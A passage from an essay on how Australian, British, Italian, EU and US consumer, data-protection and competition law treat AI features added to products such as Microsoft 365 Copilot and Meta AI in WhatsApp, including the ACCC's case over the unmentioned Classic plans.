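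The company also relies on its invitation to subscribers to learn how to manage their subscription, "including how to cancel", but someone who wanted to keep the software had little reason to follow it. Microsoft cites its January 2025 announcement too, in which it wrote that existing subscribers could switch to Classic "for a limited time". Subscribers who renewed in November and December had already paid the higher price by then. The affected customer in the ACCC's example received the first email on 9 January and the second on 13 April. The second email came months after the announcement and still gave cancelling as the only way to avoid the increase.

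Microsoft's Australian subsidiary argues separately that it only resold the subscriptions and was not responsible for what its parent company wrote.

Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle with its main arguments. The firm sells consumer law advice to businesses, so it has some interest in having them take the case seriously, but its reasoning follows from how Australian courts usually read advertisements and notices. Microsoft's apology will not settle the matter, since a company can regret an unclear email and still deny that it broke the law. Maddocks reported on the defence in July 2026, and no judgment or trial date had appeared by early December.

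### A case about an omission

The ACCC alleges that Microsoft gave subscribers the false impressions that they had to accept Copilot to keep their subscription, that they had to pay more to keep it, and that their only other choice was to cancel. Australian law prohibits misleading conduct in general, and specifically false statements about prices, whether someone needs a product and a customer's rights. A company can also mislead customers by not telling them something likely to affect their decision, if they could reasonably expect to be told. Judges consider what overall impression the emails would give an ordinary, reasonable reader.

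The ACCC's evidence is Microsoft's emails to subscribers and a page in the cancellation process, so it does not have to prove that Copilot is dangerous or makes mistakes. The two Gmail users who sued Google failed at first because they could not show that Gemini had read any of their messages, but the ACCC does not face that obstacle. It measures subscribers' loss as the difference between the two plans' published prices.

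The subscriber's reasons do not matter much either. In its filing, the ACCC says people might have chosen Classic to save money, to avoid AI, or both. Someone with an exaggerated fear of Copilot therefore gets the same protection as someone who has studied its error rates. That seems right for a risk that hardly anyone can measure, because the law protects the choice without having to decide who judged the risk correctly.

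People's preferences come back into the case when the court has to put a figure on the harm. If all 2.7 million subscribers had stayed on the dearer plans for a year, they would have paid between

2.7 million × $40 = $108 million

and 2.7 million × $60 = $162 million extra, depending on their plans. By the ACCC's own measure, though, only those who would have chosen Classic lost anything. If that was one in five, the loss would be about $22 million to $32 million a year, and if it was half, $54 million to $81 million. The maximum penalty for each breach is $50 million, three times the benefit the company gained or, if the court cannot work out the benefit, 30 per cent of its adjusted turnover for the period, whichever is greater. The court would have to estimate how many people would have turned down an offer that they never had the chance to compare.

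The ACCC often uses consumer law. Sinha (2026), in *Is consumer law becoming the ACCC's tool of choice against Big Tech?*, counted 20 active consumer-law cases in July, eight of them involving online platforms.

### The same plans in Britain and Italy

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar investigation on 27 July 2026. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that British subscribers on the yearly Personal plan pay £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 for Classic. Subscribers reached the cheaper plan the same way as in Australia. *How to avoid Microsoft 365 price rises*, a guide from the British consumer organisation Which?, told readers to click "Cancel Subscription" and wait for Classic to appear.

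The CMA's public case record, *Microsoft* (2026), describes an investigation into whether Microsoft clearly told customers about their options and the difference in cost before they renewed. The CMA expected to gather evidence until December and had made no finding. It is using existing law because new British rules on subscriptions do not take effect until spring 2027, according to TLT's *CMA launch consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions*.

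Microsoft may have a stronger defence in Britain. Copilot reached British subscribers in January 2025, when the company's global announcement mentioned Classic. Australians had begun renewing at the higher price two months earlier. If Microsoft relied on the announcement, the CMA would have to show that a sentence near the end of it was not enough. Most subscribers have no reason to read a company's blog before paying a bill, so the emails will probably matter more in Britain too.

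The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened its own investigation in June. It is concerned that Microsoft did not make it clear enough that it had added AI, and that automatically moving subscribers to a more expensive plan may have unduly restricted their freedom of choice. Microsoft said it would cooperate (Calatayud, *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles*). Three regulators have now questioned the same launch, but they are looking at much the same conduct, so the newer investigations add little evidence that Microsoft broke the law.

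### Products this law does not reach

The ACCC's case depends on Microsoft having left the Classic plans out of its emails, which would have been accurate if those plans had never existed. The case would not oblige a vendor to offer a version without AI. WhatsApp, for example, has no setting for removing its assistant, so it has no such option to disclose. A vendor could avoid this kind of lawsuit either by telling customers about the cheaper plan or by getting rid of it, and getting rid of it would leave customers who distrust AI worse off. The lawyers Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung see Microsoft's move as part of a wider effort to make money from AI through existing subscriptions, so other vendors will probably face the same decision.

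A company can also mislead people about a free product, but the ACCC measures loss by the difference in price, which is zero when both versions are free. A Gmail user who would have refused Gemini if Google had asked paid the same before and after. Any claim for compensation would have to rest on lost privacy or a harmful mistake, which are much harder to prove than a price difference. The Australian case also covers only home plans, so it doesn't help employees whose company adds Copilot to the software they have to use.

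Even a complete email, with both plans and both prices, would have told subscribers nothing about how often Copilot's summaries are wrong.

The process is also slow. Two years after the first emails, there was no ruling, and Which? had reported that Microsoft might withdraw Classic in mid-2026, before any court could decide whether subscribers should have been told about it. In its contribution to the OECD's *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), Australia acknowledged that a company can abandon one practice under pressure and get the same result with another, leaving the regulator to start again. It added that courts are not used to the kind of evidence the ACCC has about manipulative design. The ACCC wants a general ban on unfair trading practices, which Australian governments have agreed to introduce. Under the ban, the ACCC could challenge a design that steers people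 even if no email contained a false statement.

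## European Union law: duties to inform and limits on defaults

The ACCC could sue Microsoft because the company had a plan without AI and didn't mention that plan in its emails. European Union law deals with embedded AI features more directly, through rules on AI notices, personal data and screen design. WhatsApp's blue Meta AI button is a good test of these rules because users can't remove it.

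### Who must say that AI is involved

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets out four duties. Some apply to providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own names, and others to deployers, the organisations or professionals that use those systems.

| Situation | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person interacts directly with an AI system | Provider | Design the system so that the person learns it is AI | The interaction is obviously with AI |
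| AI makes or alters text, images, sound or video | Provider | Mark the result so that software can detect it | Standard editing, or no substantial change to the user's material |
| AI reads emotions or sorts people by bodily features | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it | None for ordinary vendors |
| A deepfake, or AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI made or altered it | Text that a person has reviewed and a publisher takes responsibility for |

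All four duties have exceptions for law enforcement. People must get the information by the time they first interact with the system or see its output. The duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and a company that breaches them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define interaction as a two-way exchange. A single question and reply is enough, so the first duty covers chatbots and voice assistants. It does not cover spam filters, translation tools, text completion or background systems whose output the user can only look at. An email summary probably falls outside it too, because the reader can't reply to the summary.

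The vendor may still have to mark the summary's text, since the guidelines seem to treat summarising as more than rearranging existing material. But the mark is meant for software, so readers won't see it unless the email program displays it.

The exception for obvious cases is narrow. It applies only if a reasonably well-informed and observant member of the provider's likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with AI. It isn't enough that most people have heard of chatbots. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a chatbot that children or elderly people may use generally does not. A line in the terms and conditions doesn't meet the duty to inform on its own, nor does a general statement that a website's services use AI.

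An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days before Article 50 began to apply. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2 December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties. The amendment gave providers more time to meet the duty to mark AI output if their systems were on the market before 2 August. The other transparency duties were not delayed, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

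The postponed rules include the Act's main duty on accuracy, which requires providers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions how accurate the system is. An ordinary email summariser isn't high-risk, so even after 2027 this duty wouldn't require its provider to tell users its error rate.

Article 50 would also have done little to protect the people shown in Instagram's generated pictures if Meta had kept that tool. The Act does not count someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes as a deployer, so a user who made a fake holiday photo of a neighbour as a joke would not have had to label it. Meta would only have had to add the invisible mark.

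### Data protection by default

The AI Act leaves data protection law in place, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The most relevant rule on defaults is Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which a company may by default process only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data the company collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. The company also may not, by default, make someone's data accessible to an indefinite number of people. In 2022 the Irish regulator fined Meta €405 million over Instagram, partly because children's accounts had been public by default.

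What Article 25 allows by default depends heavily on how a company describes its purpose. If the purpose is to summarise a user's email, the program needs to read all of it, and Article 25 does not by itself require the feature to be off by default. It does stop the vendor from using the same setting to keep the messages for a year or train a model on them, because summarising doesn't require either.

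A company also needs a legal ground for each purpose for which it uses personal data. One such ground is consent, which requires a clear action by the user, so a feature that relies on it has to be opt-in. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019, in a case about cookies, that a box ticked in advance does not count as consent. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it.

Another ground is legitimate interest. The company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses don't outweigh its own. It can then start using the data without asking, and people can object afterwards, so in practice the feature is opt-out. In May 2025 a court in Cologne accepted this ground in a preliminary ruling and refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

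The EU's ePrivacy Directive gives private messages stronger protection. With some exceptions, it forbids outsiders to intercept or store communications without the consent of the users concerned. This may help explain why Google leaves Gmail's smart features off by default in Europe. The plural "users" is awkward for any AI that reads mail, because it suggests that the sender must also consent, and the sender has usually not been asked.

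### Deceptive design, now and as proposed

An opt-in setting protects people only if the vendor presents the choice fairly. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms to design screens that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because it sold blue "verified" ticks without meaningfully checking buyers' identities.

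*The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, describes two large gaps in the ban. The ban applies only to online platforms, meaning services that spread users' material to the public. It also excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers, so data protection authorities would normally handle a misleading request for consent to AI training.

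On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to close the first gap. The act would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, and the 27 national laws based on it, with one regulation. Its Article 10 would ban manipulative design by any business that deals with consumers online. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on the proposal, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

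The proposal blacklists ten deceptive designs. According to Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, which relied on reports of a leaked draft, they include wrongly suggesting that no alternative exists and repeatedly pressing people to change a choice they have made. The first resembles the ACCC's allegation against Microsoft in Australia. The second could apply to an email program that keeps offering its assistant to a user who has already declined it.

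Under the EU Digital Fairness Act, continuing to use a service would explicitly count as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). Regulators could then act against a vendor that misled people into staying with a free email program, without having to show that anyone overpaid. The scholars describe this as confirming how the old directive had come to be interpreted, so it would mainly remove doubt.

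Article 17 would require an off switch for some features. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), it would cover features that a service designs to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee having that effect. Examples include autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions. The digital rights network EDRi had asked for more in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), which called for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default.

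The Commission considered switching such features off for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at EDRi, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that 58 per cent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design favoured opt-in. That figure is weak evidence of public opinion, since people who answer a Commission consultation and already want regulation are likely to prefer the stricter option.

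### The Meta AI button, step by step

Meta added its AI assistant to WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025. People can press a blue circle and type a question, or call on the assistant in a chat with others.

Meta must tell users that they are dealing with AI when they start talking to the assistant. It can't rely on the exception for cases where this is obvious, because WhatsApp is open to the general public, including teenagers. The duty is still easy to meet, since the name "Meta AI" already makes this fairly clear and, under the guidelines, one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. When someone uses the assistant in a group chat, everyone sees its reply, so the other members should probably also be able to tell that it comes from AI. The GDPR also requires Meta to explain what it does with users' questions, its legal basis for doing so and how long it keeps them.

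No rule requires Meta to have the button off by default, because Article 50 of the AI Act covers what users must be told, and the GDPR covers personal data, of which a button nobody has pressed needs little or none. Meta says that the assistant can read only the messages people share with it. If the assistant instead summarised every unread chat without being asked, Meta would be processing private messages from people who may never have agreed to it, and an opt-out default would be much harder to defend.

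The GDPR matters more after someone presses the button. Answering a question about a rash and using it to choose advertisements are separate purposes, so Meta would need a legal ground for each. When Meta began using conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements in December 2025, it left out the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. European users thus had a better default than Americans, although the blue circle would have looked the same to both.

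I found no current EU rule that would make the button removable.

 

Users can withdraw consent or object to some uses of their data, but neither right lets them remove an assistant's icon from an app. The DSA covers WhatsApp's public Channels as an online platform but doesn't cover private messaging. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies, comes closest to giving users a right of removal. It requires those companies to let users uninstall apps from an operating system and change certain defaults on operating systems, browsers and virtual assistants. The Act covers WhatsApp as a messaging service, so phone owners can delete the whole app but have no right to delete the assistant inside it.

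The proposed Article 17 probably wouldn't change this, because a circle that does nothing until someone presses it is hard to describe as encouraging compulsive use. That description would fit a companion chatbot that urges a lonely user to keep talking much better.

### What the competition authorities did

Competition authorities have acted more forcefully than anyone else against Meta AI in WhatsApp. In July 2025 the Italian authority opened an investigation into Meta for building the assistant into WhatsApp without users asking for it. This is the official action closest to users' own complaint, but the authority was concerned that Meta might be using its dominance in messaging to win customers for its AI and shut out competitors.

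Meta then changed its terms to keep rival general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT off WhatsApp from January 2026. In December 2025, the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend those terms, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. Meta offered to let rivals in for a fee. According to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026), the Commission considered the fee too high for competitors to sustain and threatened in April to force Meta to restore free access.

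On 9 June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free and gave it five working days to comply, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue for disobeying it. Meta said it would appeal and called the order "regulatory overreach" that let OpenAI use a paid product for free. In the full decision, summarised in MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified keeping rivals out.

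Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible, said the aim was to preserve Europeans' freedom to choose which assistant they use on WhatsApp (Dell'Omodarme (2026), in *La Commissione Europea ordina a Meta di ripristinare l'accesso a WhatsApp*). The order helps people who would rather use ChatGPT, but it changes nothing for those who want no assistant, because the blue circle remains in the app.

### How the rules bear on perceived risk

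The rules were written for several purposes, and reducing users' worry was rarely the main one. They can still be compared on the factors that the research found to affect how people judge risk.

| Rule | Uncertainty | Control | Reasons for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system is AI | Settles whether AI is present, but not how often it errs | None | Few |
| GDPR | Users can learn the purposes and storage times, if they read the notice | Over data, through consent or objection | Regulators can inspect and fine |
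| DSA ban on deceptive design | Removes some false impressions | Protects choices the platform already offers | Regulators can fine, but only platforms |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | The same, for all traders | An off switch for compulsive features | Depends on the final text |
| WhatsApp order | None | A choice between assistants | None |

The Commission intends Article 50 to help people trust AI to an appropriate degree and avoid relying on it too much. A notice alone is a weak way to do this, as the experiments on labels and general warnings showed.

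The GDPR does more to justify users' trust than to make them feel it. Unlike the Gmail users who sued in California, a European user can complain to a data protection authority without proving any loss, and the authority can order the company to hand over information and give access to its systems. In principle, this works quite well for risks that users can't observe themselves. But few users will know this, and an authority can't vouch for a feature it has never investigated.

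The largest gap in these rules is users' control over the feature itself. The DSA protects a choice from manipulation only where the vendor has offered one, and the GDPR protects choices about data. A vendor can comply with all these rules and still put an AI button in a product that people need every day. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that users of messaging apps must have an accessible way to disable the AI's access to their conversations. That right would be narrower than a right to remove the button, but it would address the access, which is the part of the problem that can harm someone.

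### The United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 50 or of data protection by default. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a law that bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

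In 2017, Everalbum added face recognition to its photo storage app, Ever, to group users' photos by the people in them. The FTC alleged that the company had told users the feature would stay off unless they turned it on, when for most of them it was already on and they had no way to turn it off. Everalbum settled in 2021 and had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

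That remedy is tougher than a notice, and it applies to the AI itself. But the FTC's accusation about the default depended on Everalbum's false statement. If Everalbum had announced that face recognition was on for everyone, the FTC would have had to argue that the default was unfair, which is harder. It is harder still when there is an off switch, because the vendor can reply that unhappy users could have avoided the injury. American vendors thus have a legal reason to provide a switch, even though no general rule requires one. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that companies in Europe might similarly defend a manipulative design by pointing to its off switch.

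### Notice fatigue, cost and delay

Critics of these rules say that people will stop reading notices, and studies of consent requests support them to a degree. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed variations of a consent request to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were more likely to accept when the request looked more like a software licence agreement. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that people had grown used to such agreements and accepted them blindly. Since these users had installed a program to protect their privacy, the general public is unlikely to be more careful.

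Many cookie banners, however, are built to be tiresome. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that only 11.8 per cent of the consent notices on 680 popular British websites met the minimum requirements they had drawn from European law. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but an effect that large gives websites an obvious reason to hide the button. Companies seeking consent therefore cause some of the fatigue that critics blame on the law. Domínguez de Olazábal makes the same argument and expects the same outcome for badly designed off switches, with industry citing users' frustration as a reason to weaken the rules.

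Fatigue also depends on the number of notices. Someone who sees ten cookie banners a day and spends five seconds on each spends about five hours a year on them. If the same person uses 30 products with an AI assistant and each shows one five-second notice before the first conversation, the total is two and a half minutes. Article 50 will cause little fatigue if vendors stick to one notice, and the guidelines warn them about "banner blindness". The guidelines also recommend periodic reminders for riskier uses such as health advice, which would make fatigue more likely.

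A feature that is off by default needs no notice until the user looks for it. The interruptions come from vendors that want more people to turn it on. Regulators could therefore keep requiring consent but reduce fatigue by limiting how often a vendor may ask, as the proposed blacklist would.

There is little evidence on cost. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That estimate covers the whole proposal, from subscriptions to games, so the value of an AI switch cannot be worked out from it. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 12 months is a short time to redesign interfaces across the whole consumer internet. Mozilla, which is far smaller than Meta, built and released a switch for Firefox within about ten weeks of promising it, though it had started planning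 earlier.

European rules seem to delay features. Meta AI reached WhatsApp users in Europe about eleven months after Meta launched it widely in the United States, and Meta blamed the complexity of European regulation. Apple kept its AI features off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, citing the Digital Markets Act. Vendors choose what to hold back and have an interest in blaming the law, so their explanations deserve some skepticism. Still, Europeans who would have found the features useful went without them for months.

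The wait had an unplanned advantage for Apple's customers in the EU. By the time the features reached their iPhones, Apple had paused the news summaries that produced the false BBC headline.
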